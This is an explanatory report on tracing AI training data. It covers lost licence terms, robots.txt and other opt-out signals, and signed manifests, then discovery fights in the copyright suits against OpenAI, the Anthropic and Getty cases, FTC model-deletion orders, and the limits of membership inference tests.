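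2. **Cleaned corpus.** A research team extracts the main text and throws away menus and footers, including any copyright line. Its software then removes duplicates. If a gardening forum had copied the essay, the software may keep the forum's copy, and the recorded address now points to the wrong site.
3. **Mixture.** A developer combines this corpus with dozens of others in chosen proportions. The mixture may have a single licence label, or none, and the beekeeper's terms no longer appear anywhere. Someone may also have used a model to turn the essay into quiz questions, which are derived data.
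4. **Training batch.** Software converts the text to tokens and packs them next to pieces of unrelated documents. The batch is now a block of numbers. An auditor can get from it back to the essay only if the developer kept an index of which document went where.

Copying causes the same problem with code. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) traced files from The Stack, a large dataset of source code, to the projects where they first appeared. If a file's recorded origin was a different project, the study compared the two projects' licences for possible violations.

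Even a careful developer can also miss licence terms that were lost several steps upstream. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand. The makers of one of them, OLMo 3, had deliberately avoided data generated by Meta's Llama models because of Llama's licence. But they used prompts from a dataset called OpenThoughts3, some of which came from another dataset, Big-Math, whose makers had rewritten them with Llama 3.1. Similarly, an early version of Anthropic's Claude 4 repeated falsehoods that Claude 3 had invented, and the company worked out that it had accidentally scraped Claude 3's output from the web.

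Hong and colleagues recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. All but one of their maps include sources that nobody had named. The map of OLMo 3, whose developers publish their data, has 681 items, while the map of GPT-4 has 38. The gap mostly reflects how much each developer disclosed, and GPT-4 may well have had as many dependencies.

### Opt-out signals

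The beekeeper could also state her wishes in a form that crawlers read, usually a robots.txt file. In this text file, a site's owner lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site they should not visit. Such signals have legal weight in the EU, where text and data mining of lawfully accessible content is allowed unless the rightholder has reserved the right "by machine-readable means". The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these reservations.

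A robots.txt file records much less than a licence does. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, points out that the file cannot separate training from search indexing, state a price or a licence, or verify that a program calling itself GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler. Site owners also have to know the name of every crawler they want to keep out. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5% of sites had blocked two crawler names that Anthropic does not recognize as its own, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot. The file also applies to a site rather than a work, so if a gardening forum copies an essay, the forum's robots.txt applies to that copy.

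Newer formats fix some of this. Content Signals, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, lets an owner add a line that refuses training while allowing search. However, the signal may not reflect the owner's decision. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that between 0.7% and 3.8% of each country's sites opted out of AI training. Web platforms' and hosting companies' default settings produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 15% to 20% of those in Poland, Hungary and Germany. When owners had to switch the opt-out on themselves, at most 2.1% of a vendor's sites had it. The low rate is not evidence of consent, since many owners have probably never seen the setting.

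Audits that sample sites from a web crawl also tend to undercount opt-outs, because the crawl leaves out sites that block its crawler. Lawenda took his lists of sites from Common Crawl. By comparing the Slovak list with a random sample from the national domain registry, he estimated that the list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

Finally, a robots.txt file does not show whether anyone obeyed it. Compliance is voluntary, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), which also cites an earlier test in which crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the instructions. A developer whose crawler obeys the file can still get the same page from a vendor or an old archive.

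### What a signature adds

Anyone can edit an ordinary provenance record, so some organisations sign theirs. The signer uses a secret key to produce a digital signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

The best-known system is Content Credentials, which follows C2PA, a standard from an industry coalition. As Balan and colleagues explain, a camera or editing program attaches a manifest to a file, recording who made it, how and when, along with any "ingredients", the source files used to make it. If the ingredients have their own manifests, these are linked to show the file's history. A hash ties each manifest to one exact file. The manifest can also include a flag about AI training, so a photographer's refusal could stay attached to the photograph, unlike a refusal in a robots.txt file.

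Cropping or resizing a photograph changes its hash, so the signature in its provenance record no longer matches. Editing software can sign the new version, but then everyone has to trust that software, and an attacker who compromised it could sign anything. Invisible watermarks and content fingerprints can reconnect an altered picture to its record, but they don't help if the developer's processing discards the record and nobody looks for it again.

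Datasets and models can have signed manifests too. Suppose a vendor sells a developer 40,000 essays with a signed manifest that lists each file's hash and states that the vendor holds a licence for each essay. If a dispute follows, the vendor cannot deny making that statement, and neither side can swap the files undetected. An unsigned web page would not give a court this evidence.

The signature on a vendor's manifest would be just as valid if the vendor had no licences. If the uploader of Books3 had signed its MIT label, the signature would have passed every check. The manifest also covers only the files it lists, so it does not show whether the developer trained on another 60,000 essays. Jia and colleagues make the same point about images, whose signed histories can be valid and still omit the event in dispute. Hardware that signs a record of the training run can tie a dataset's hash to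 a model, but a manifest alone cannot.

Adoption is also a problem. SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX, two existing formats for software inventories, can describe the whole chain from dataset to application, but according to Jewitt and colleagues, nothing fills them in automatically.

### Cost, scale and terms that change

Cost is a reasonable objection to tracing datasets, but it is weaker than it was in 2023, at least for public datasets with web pages. It was never very strong for the largest developers, who could afford to hire lawyers for the work. In the LG test, professional lawyers took about 40 minutes and cost $207 per dataset, while the agent took 53 seconds and cost $0.29. Checking the 3,612 datasets that Kim and colleagues began with would therefore cost about $750,000 by hand and about $1,000 by machine. The agent was also more accurate, matching 81% of the reference list of dependencies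 against the lawyers' 64%, although LG built both the agent and the test.

Scale is a stronger objection to licence audits. C4, a text corpus made from a single Common Crawl snapshot, draws on 15.9 million web domains, and no legal team could read the terms of them all. Software can classify terms pages in bulk, but only if the terms are online. In the LG study, the agent found licence terms for only 8,072 of 17,429 datasets, models and other items, and a manual review found that it missed the rest mainly because their terms were not online.

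Sources also change their rules after collection. C4 was collected in April 2019, four years before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so no site could have named that crawler in its robots.txt at the time. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al.) used monthly copies from the Wayback Machine to track the rules of 14,000 domains behind C4 and two similar corpora. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these corpora came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the crawlers studied. By April 2024, the share had risen to 5% to 7% overall, and from under 3% to between 20% and 33% among the largest sources. News sites changed most, from 3% to nearly 45%.

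A developer who downloaded C4 in 2020 did not ignore refusals that site owners posted in 2023. It is less clear whether a developer who downloads the same old copy today is ignoring them, since the corpus still contains pages from sites that now refuse. Whether a later refusal applies to an earlier copy is a legal question that an auditor cannot answer from the data. But a provenance record could preserve the facts a court would need, namely the crawl date and copies of the site's robots.txt and terms page from that day. Without those copies, an auditor has to reconstruct the old rules from the Wayback Machine, which has gaps.

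## Training data inspected by court order, and models deleted by regulators' order

A lawsuit can force a developer to disclose unpublished datasets and the records behind them. During discovery, a stage before a civil trial in the United States, each side must give the other the relevant evidence it holds. A judge can order a developer to let its opponent search the training data, hand over internal messages and send a witness to testify under oath, and can punish it for refusing. But the plaintiff first needs a plausible claim. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached examples of OpenAI's models reproducing its articles. The case is now in Manhattan's federal court alongside suits by the Daily News and its sister papers, Ziff Davis, the Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and a group of book authors.

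### The inspection room

In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for a list of every item in its training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the data instead. In September OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had no tools to search the datasets efficiently, and that searching would take either side a very long time. They proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops on which the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts could run their own searches. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises discovery in the case, ordered the company to set it up. This account comes from a July 2026 motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), so it is one side's version.

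Microsoft also held some data that it had used in the later stages of training OpenAI's models. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2025) sets out how the plaintiffs could inspect it. Microsoft had to put the data on a secured laptop in a secure room, with search tools. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts had to give five days' notice, show photo identification and sign a log. They could leave searches running overnight and, with Microsoft's approval, bring in their own software.

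Only approved lawyers and experts could see the data, so a reporter could not look for her own articles. They could not bring phones or drives into the room, or copy any training data into their notes. They could write down file names, the number of hits and match scores. If they wanted a passage as evidence, they saved it in a folder called "Print Request", and Microsoft had seven business days to produce it or object. Microsoft's staff could watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying.

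This is level 2c access, the fullest kind in Shen and colleagues' scheme, but it doesn't show whether the developer trained on the data it is showing. The rules required Microsoft to produce the data as it kept it in the ordinary course of business, but did not require a hash recorded at the time of training, which the plaintiffs could have compared with the files on the laptop. A court relies instead on sworn testimony and the penalties for lying.

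### Erased results and a disputed search tool

The San Francisco room worked badly at first. According to News Plaintiffs, the first week brought nearly a dozen disruptions, and OpenAI refused to install some of the plaintiffs' software and shut down searches that were still running. On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the plaintiffs' two virtual machines (simulated computers). eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* reports that they told the judge they had "no reason to believe" that the erasure was intentional. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the plaintiffs had requested. The two sides then disputed whether the material had been deleted or merely reformatted, according to *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results*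 (Mealey's, 2024).

The training data was unharmed. But a verifier who works on the developer's machines also depends on the developer to preserve the verifier's results, and a court can't easily tell an accident from interference.

The more serious dispute is whether the plaintiffs needed to do the searching at all. Judge Wang ordered a second deposition of OpenAI's designated witness, Vincent Monaco, after finding that the objections and answers at the first had "impeded, delayed and frustrated the fair examination of OpenAI". Monaco testified again in April 2026, six weeks after fact discovery closed. News Plaintiffs say his answers revealed that OpenAI had already built tools to search its training datasets for their content, as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe that dated from May 2022. If so, the company could have answered the Times's main question in early 2024.

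The public version of the motion blacks out most of Monaco's testimony, so outsiders cannot judge how well it supports the accusation. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies misrepresenting its ability to search. The publishers have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and to instruct the jury that the full logs would have shown systematic copying.

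That sample is evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, not of what OpenAI trained on, but the history of the logs shows how easily records disappear. In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers say OpenAI continued deleting logs, including about 5% of the conversations picked for the sample. OpenAI denies violating the order, which it had publicly criticized for overriding users' choice to delete their chats. In October 2025 the two sides agreed to end the requirement to keep new logs.

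Despite the difficulties, the inspection produced a far better answer than any public summary. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million articles, and their experts contend that 6.3 million of them were used in training, according to PPC Land. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence that the other 4.5 million or so were copied. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its filtered copy of Common Crawl and some of the datasets it built itself contained news articles.

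The experts' failure to find the other 4.5 million articles does not prove that OpenAI left them out, since a search can miss altered copies and any dataset that OpenAI did not hand over. But a plaintiff has to prove copying, so in court an article that nobody can find counts in the developer's favour. The judge can therefore decide the case without verifying that the articles were excluded. Two governments checking compliance with a treaty might instead want the developer to have to prove that it left data out.

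### The deleted book datasets

No expert could search two of OpenAI's datasets, because the company had deleted them. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed "Books1" and "Books2", of 12 billion and 55 billion tokens, and described them only as internet-based collections of books. In a September 2026 brief, the authors suing OpenAI say that both came from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, and that OpenAI's staff called them "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" until the company published the paper (Class Plaintiffs, 2026). They also say that OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on versions of the datasets. The paper's entry gave a type and a size, which made it a reasonable training-data summary by the standards of AB 2013, but nobody could have learned from it where the books came from.

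OpenAI deleted its LibGen files in the summer of 2022, about a year before the first authors sued. It told the authors in March 2024 that the datasets were gone. According to Class Plaintiffs' *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), these are the only training datasets that OpenAI says it has ever deleted.

The authors suing OpenAI then tried to find out why it had deleted the books. OpenAI first said that the books were not being used, then withdrew that explanation and claimed that its reasons were confidential legal advice, according to the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). In November 2025 Judge Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up the right to keep its legal discussions of the deletion secret, because it could not deny knowingly infringing while withholding evidence that might contradict the denial. She had read some of the messages and thought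 them "likely probative of willfulness", according to Whitford (2025), in *OpenAI discussions about deleting pirated books not privileged, US judge rules*. Willful infringement carries much higher damages. She ordered OpenAI to hand over its written communications with in-house lawyers about the reasons for the deletion, according to New York Daily News (2025), and OpenAI filed an objection in December. In their 2026 brief, the authors attribute the deletion to "legal concerns".

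The files are gone, but the download records, the staff messages and the records that employees made during the deletion could still support an inclusion claim. Class Plaintiffs cite all of these for the 194 books in their motion, and state that OpenAI and Microsoft do not dispute copying the books. They could make the case because OpenAI's employees had written so much down, and they might have had very little evidence against a developer that deleted its messages along with the data.

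### What the case has cost, and where it stands

In late 2026 the parties were arguing mostly about whether the companies needed permission to train on the works. The companies say the training was fair use. On 4 September both sides asked District Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that Stein had not yet ruled. A trial may follow his ruling, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

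Discovery produced evidence that no test of a finished model could, bearing on how OpenAI obtained its data and what its managers knew about it. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was told that employees had found a "hack" around the Times's paywall, he replied "ah nice", according to passages unsealed on 17 September and reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence*. Judge Wang had also ordered OpenAI to produce parts of Brockman's journal, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

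All this has taken nearly three years. The publishers count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences on the discovery disputes behind their sanctions motion alone. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). A freelance photographer could not pay for litigation on this scale without joining a class action, and writers outside the case learn only what the court unseals.

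The models in the authors' suit date from 2020 to 2024, and OpenAI has released several generations since. A court can award damages for old training runs, but litigation is much too slow for a verifier who wants to check a run before the developer releases the model.

### Anthropic's pirated library

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in San Francisco in August 2024, and their case moved much faster. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic had obtained its books. In early 2021 its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, the pirated collection that circulated under an MIT label. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen. In July 2022 the company added at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

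The judge drew these facts from internal records and testimony, not from tests of Claude, Anthropic's model, which could not have shown whether it was trained on a pirated file or a scanned copy of a novel. Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He called piracy of books that were available to buy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", which Class Plaintiffs now quote against OpenAI. They also say that Mann was one of the employees who downloaded books from LibGen for OpenAI before he left. Soni reports in *Authors Suing OpenAI Over ChatGPT Want Anthropic Founders' Files* that they asked a court for those files in November 2025.

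Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. These works are a small fraction of the seven million pirated files, partly because the files included many duplicates and partly because a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a timely US copyright registration to qualify. The lawyers could list the covered works because Anthropic still had the files, along with catalogues of titles and authors.

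The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies of them, unless it has another legal duty to keep them. The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model. The New York Times reported that Anthropic said, as part of the settlement, that it had not used pirated works to build any model it released to the public. This exclusion claim covers millions of books, and the case ended before a trial could test it.

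Anthropic paid a settlement over a library it had kept, while OpenAI had deleted its data, leaving the authors who sued it to prove their case from messages and logs. Other developers may conclude that they should delete a risky dataset once training is over. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but before that point the law generally leaves it free to delete data. Requiring developers to keep training records, or at least a hash and a list of titles, would remove some of the incentive to delete.

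### Where the training took place

Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability accepted that it had trained the model on at least some of Getty's pictures. But UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, and Stability said that the training had taken place elsewhere. In December 2023 the High Court refused to dismiss the claim before trial, because some evidence suggested that training had taken place in the UK and disclosure might settle the question.

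Getty found no evidence in disclosure that the training took place in the UK, so it dropped the training claim near the end of the trial in June 2025. Stability had used rented cloud computers in other countries. Getty's main remaining argument was that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025 because she found that the weights do not store or reproduce the pictures. Getty received permission to appeal, and is also suing Stability in the United States.

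A model's weights don't show where it was trained or whether its data was licensed. Evidence of the location is in cloud contracts, invoices and access logs. The cloud company has its own copies of many of these records, so they are harder for a developer to falsify or lose than its own notes. EU law tries to avoid the need to prove location. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, a developer selling a general-purpose model in the EU should respect EU copyright opt-outs wherever the training took place.

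### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further than the courts in the copyright cases. In several settlements it has required companies to delete models as well as the data used to train them. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, and it is meant to stop companies from benefiting from data they had no right to use.

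| Case | The problem with the data | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | It built face recognition from photos in its Ever storage app and misled users about this. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. | Photos from closed accounts, face data taken without express consent, and any model or algorithm developed with users' face data |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected data from children as young as eight without proper notice to parents or their consent. | The data, unless parents consented, and any model or algorithm developed with it |
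| Rite Aid, 2023 | The pharmacy chain's face recognition cameras wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. | The images, and any data, model or algorithm derived from them |

In all three cases the company itself certified the deletion in a written statement to the FTC, under penalty of perjury. Rite Aid also had to tell the outside firms that had received its images or models to delete them, and ask for written confirmation. Rite Aid had to hire an outside assessor to review its information security programme, but none of the orders required an independent auditor to check the deletion.

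The FTC can check more than the public can, because its orders let it demand records and further sworn reports, and interview employees. If it found that a company had kept a forbidden model, it could go to court for civil penalties. The sworn statements do not have to be published, so a user of the Ever app could not read the promise about her photos.

To comply, a company must also know where its data went. The orders cover any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, but they don't list the models. Without provenance records good enough to trace the data through each dataset and training run, a company has to guess, and may honestly swear to a list that is too short. The FTC had done part of this tracing for Everalbum, whose staff had combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to make four new datasets.

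By the time of the order, Everalbum had closed the app and become Paravision, which sells face recognition to businesses. Paravision said that its latest model, released in September 2020, used no data from Ever's users. Outsiders could confirm that the app was gone, but they could not check the claim about the new model. Handing over the new weights would not have settled the question, because researchers have proved that no one can confirm from weights alone that a developer removed the influence of particular data. Deleting the old datasets may have made the claim harder to check, because an investigator could no longer compare them with the data behind the new model. The FTC could have reduced this problem by having an outside party make and keep hashes of the forbidden files before the company destroyed them, though a hash would catch only exact copies.

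## Testing a finished model for signs of a particular document

Most people who suspect that a developer trained on their work will never get a court order to search its files, so they can only query the finished model. The main method researchers have for this is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given example was in the training data.

Tests usually start with the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. At each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The document's loss is the average over all its tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so a document the developer used tends to have a lower loss than if it had been left out.

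Shokri, Stronati and colleagues brought this kind of test to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They used commercial services from Google and Amazon to train classifiers on data that included hospital discharge records, and showed that the models' predictions could reveal whose records were in the training set. Researchers still call these tests attacks because Shokri and colleagues had an intruder in mind.

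The simplest test flags any document whose loss is below some threshold. It works badly because some texts are easy to predict even if the model never trained on them. An unseen weather report full of stock phrases may have a lower loss than an odd poem from the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tried this test on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Overall, the test was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% had been in the training set.

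### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how low a loss is for the particular example being tested. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, does this by training other models for comparison. It works as follows for a language model and one document.

1. The tester gathers data similar to the developer's and draws many random training sets from it.
2. The tester trains a reference model on each set, including the document in half of them and leaving it out of the other half.
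3. Each reference model gives a loss on the document. The tester now has two groups of losses, "in" and "out".
4. The tester fits a bell curve to each group, which requires only a mean and a variance.
5. The tester measures the loss of the developer's model on the document and reads off how likely that value is under each curve.
6. The score is the ratio of the two:

Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

where x is the document and ℓ is the loss of the developer's model on it.

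Suppose the "in" losses average 2.10, the "out" losses average 2.20, and both have a standard deviation of 0.05. A loss of 2.12 is about 3.3 times as likely if the developer used the document as if they didn't. A loss of 2.15 is halfway between the two averages, so the ratio is 1, which is no evidence either way. The tester flags the document if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed violations.

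The tester can use one set of reference models to test every document in a large pool. Each model trains on a random half of the pool, so about half the models train on any given document. Another version takes less compute because it trains only "out" models, which train without the document. The tester then checks whether the developer's model does unusually well on the document compared with them.

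At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images, while the simple loss test identified none. On a small GPT-2 language model, LiRA identified only 1.4% of the training sentences. It is still the main benchmark for tests that use reference models, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a random document from the training data higher than a random document that wasn't in it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Carlini and colleagues object to relying on the AUC because it averages over all false positive rates, including ones far too high to support an accusation. A test that identified 0.1% of the training data with certainty and guessed at the rest would have an AUC barely above 0.5, but would be much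 more useful in court than a test that was slightly better than chance on every document.

### LiRA on language models

LiRA requires training many models, and training even one large language model is expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested LiRA at a scale nobody had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on parts of the web corpus C4. Their largest pool held 100 million documents, and each model in that experiment trained on a random half of it.

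They first checked how many reference models the test needs. Going from 1 to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, but doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. They used 128 for each later attack. In the main experiment, they trained each model for one pass over its data, as is common in large training runs, with about 20 tokens per weight.

| Size of model (weights) | AUC after one pass |
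|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The test beat guessing at every model size, but its score never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at all sizes, since the data grew in proportion to the model, and they have no firm explanation for why the results rose and fell. This table is therefore a poor basis for predicting results on a commercial model hundreds of times larger.

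The test works better when a model has trained on the same data more than once. A model with 44 million weights had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset. When the researchers trained the same design twice on half the data, the AUC rose to 0.744, though the test did no better at very low false positive rates. A model with 140 million weights reached 0.797 after ten passes. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives repetition as one reason membership inference works better on fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and developers often go over them several times.

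Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 documents that LiRA scored highest for the 140-million-weight model. Of these, 713 had been in the training data, compared with the roughly 500 that guessing would have found, since half the documents in the pool were training documents. The other 287 had not, so a plaintiff who relied on the test's most confident results would have made a false accusation more than a quarter of the time. For many documents, the result could also flip if the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order.

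### Newer tests, and the problem of dates

LiRA requires the loss, which most commercial chatbots do not display. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses only the model's written output. The test has the model continue the opening of a document many times, then measures how much of the real continuation appears in these attempts as runs of matching words. The table shows three of the paper's benchmarks, which differ in how the documents were chosen.

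| Benchmark | Presumed training documents | Documents not used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | Extracts from famous books | Extracts from books published after 2023 | 0.84 to 0.91 (GPT-3.5 models) |
| WikiMIA-24 | Wikipedia articles from before 2017 | Articles written after 1 March 2024 | 0.84 (GPT-4) |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard | Pre-2017 versions of article summaries | 2024 or later versions of the same summaries | 0.57 (GPT-4) |

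Date confounds the first two results. A model trained in 2023 will predict an article about a 2024 election less accurately than one about the Roman Empire, even if it was trained on neither. The books also differ in fame. When Hallinan and colleagues compared old and new versions of the same summaries, most of GPT-4's apparent signal disappeared. They acknowledge the problem and say they kept the older benchmarks because few others exist for closed models. On such benchmarks, classifiers with no access to the model have done better than the published tests. Du and colleagues conclude that under stricter conditions the existing tests on pretraining data do no better than guessing, although LiRA's results show that a test with enough reference models can do a little better.

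Hallinan and colleagues also tested fine-tuning data and got AUCs of 0.72 to 0.85 for the Tülu models. Dates are not a problem there, but the unused documents came from instruction datasets that the Tülu team had considered and rejected, so differences between the datasets may account for part of the result.

Another approach tests the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers often publish it so that customers can check their bills. A tokenizer learns its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of symbols in its training text, so an unusual string that is common on one website can become a token. OpenAI's tokenizers, for example, contain "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, trained 96 reference tokenizers with and without each website's data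 and compared their vocabularies with the one under test. They used 4,133 websites from C4, and checked that a classifier using only the words could not tell the websites used in training from the others (its AUC was 0.513). For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their test had an AUC of 0.771 and identified 34.6% of the websites used in training, at a false positive rate of 1%.

This result is fairly clean, and training a tokenizer takes little enough compute that outsiders can repeat it. However, Tong and colleagues ran the test on tokenizers they had trained themselves, not on commercial ones with unknown data. The test also works only on whole websites, not on single articles. And a developer can reuse an old tokenizer. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which OpenAI trained on WebText, so a positive result for GPT-3 would be evidence about WebText but not about the rest of GPT-3's data.

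Another test for whole datasets, *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026), requires access to the model's weights. It compares the associations between keywords and categories in the model with those in a second model trained only on the suspect dataset. It did better on average than LiRA, but the experiments used text classifiers, such as programs that label the emotion in a sentence.

The best-controlled test of single documents is from October 2026. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the model's data and training recipe. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining. They changed nothing else, so they could compare their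 model with the institute's own release, which had not trained on the added documents.

A single exposure raised the probability the model gave to each token of a new document by about 2% on average. With the exact twin for comparison, the AUC was 0.767. At a false positive rate of 1%, the simplest version of the test detected only 3.8% of the documents used. Adjusting the scores token by token raised this to 8.8%, and also setting a separate threshold for each source raised it to 31.4%. Tests without a reference model performed close to the level of guessing. Repetition helped again, and the test detected most papers that had appeared between four and eight times.

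### Why a positive result is not proof

If 10,000 writers test a model with a method that has a 1% false positive rate, and the developer used none of their work, about 100 of them will still get a positive result. To each of those 100, it will look 99% certain that the developer used their work.

Now suppose the developer did use the work of 1,000 of the 10,000. The simplest test from the OLMo experiment, which catches 3.8%, would give a positive result for 38 of them and for about 90 of the other 9,000, so only 30% of the accusations would be correct. The best version, which catches 31.4%, would produce 314 correct accusations and 90 false ones, so 78% would be correct. A test's value as evidence therefore depends on how many of the claimants had their work used, which nobody knows.

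These calculations assume that the writers know the false positive rate, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this is impossible for a commercial model. The false positive rate is the chance that the test would flag a given article if the developer had collected it but dropped it at random before training. Measuring this would require training the model many times on the same data without the article, which an outsider cannot do.

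A test's false positive rate on other articles that the model certainly did not train on may not match its rate on the disputed article. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example. Suppose that a model not trained on the disputed article has a loss on it of 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on chance details of training, and always has a loss of 1 on other articles it did not train on. A test that treats any loss below 0.5 as a sign of training would never flag the other articles, so its false positive rate would appear to be zero, but for the disputed article it would be 50%.

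Researchers have tried three ways around the problem, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with all of them. The first compares the disputed article with articles published after the model's training data ends, which brings back the problem of dates. The second uses only articles from just before and just after that cutoff. This removes most of the difference in dates but does not work for older articles. The developer may also have collected the source long before the official cutoff, in which case none of the articles under test were in the data.

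The third uses unpublished drafts, on the theory that a model trained on the published version should predict it better than the drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer removes every extract from the novels and trains a model on the rest of the web. The model will still predict the published text much better than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. Publishing a book changes the other data, and the test cannot separate the effect of training on that data from the effect of training on the book itself.

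*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that standard tests confuse training on one exact record with training on close copies of it, and concludes that a positive score is not valid proof of an individual copyright or licensing claim. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that someone who can plant text in the training data can exploit this confusion to make a test give the wrong answer, and warns that an aggrieved author could do so to support a baseless lawsuit.

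### How strong the objection is

Some researchers reply that statistical methods can limit false accusations. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) presents a method that, like Niu and colleagues', caps the expected share of accusations that are false. This would address the case of the 10,000 writers, but both methods estimate the normal range of scores from documents the developer did not use. If those documents differ from the disputed ones, the cap may not hold, so the reply does not fully answer Zhang and colleagues' objection.

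The comparison model need not be an exact twin. Banaei and colleagues found that, when used for comparison, a version of OLMo trained with the same recipe and the same data in a different order kept 92% of the exact twin's advantage over guessing. For an open model, the obstacle is mostly the cost of training. For a closed one, the developer would have to train the comparison model itself or give the verifier its data and recipe. A court or regulator might be able to order that. But a verifier who has the data can usually search it for the document, and would need the test only if the developer had deleted some of the data, as OpenAI did with its LibGen books.

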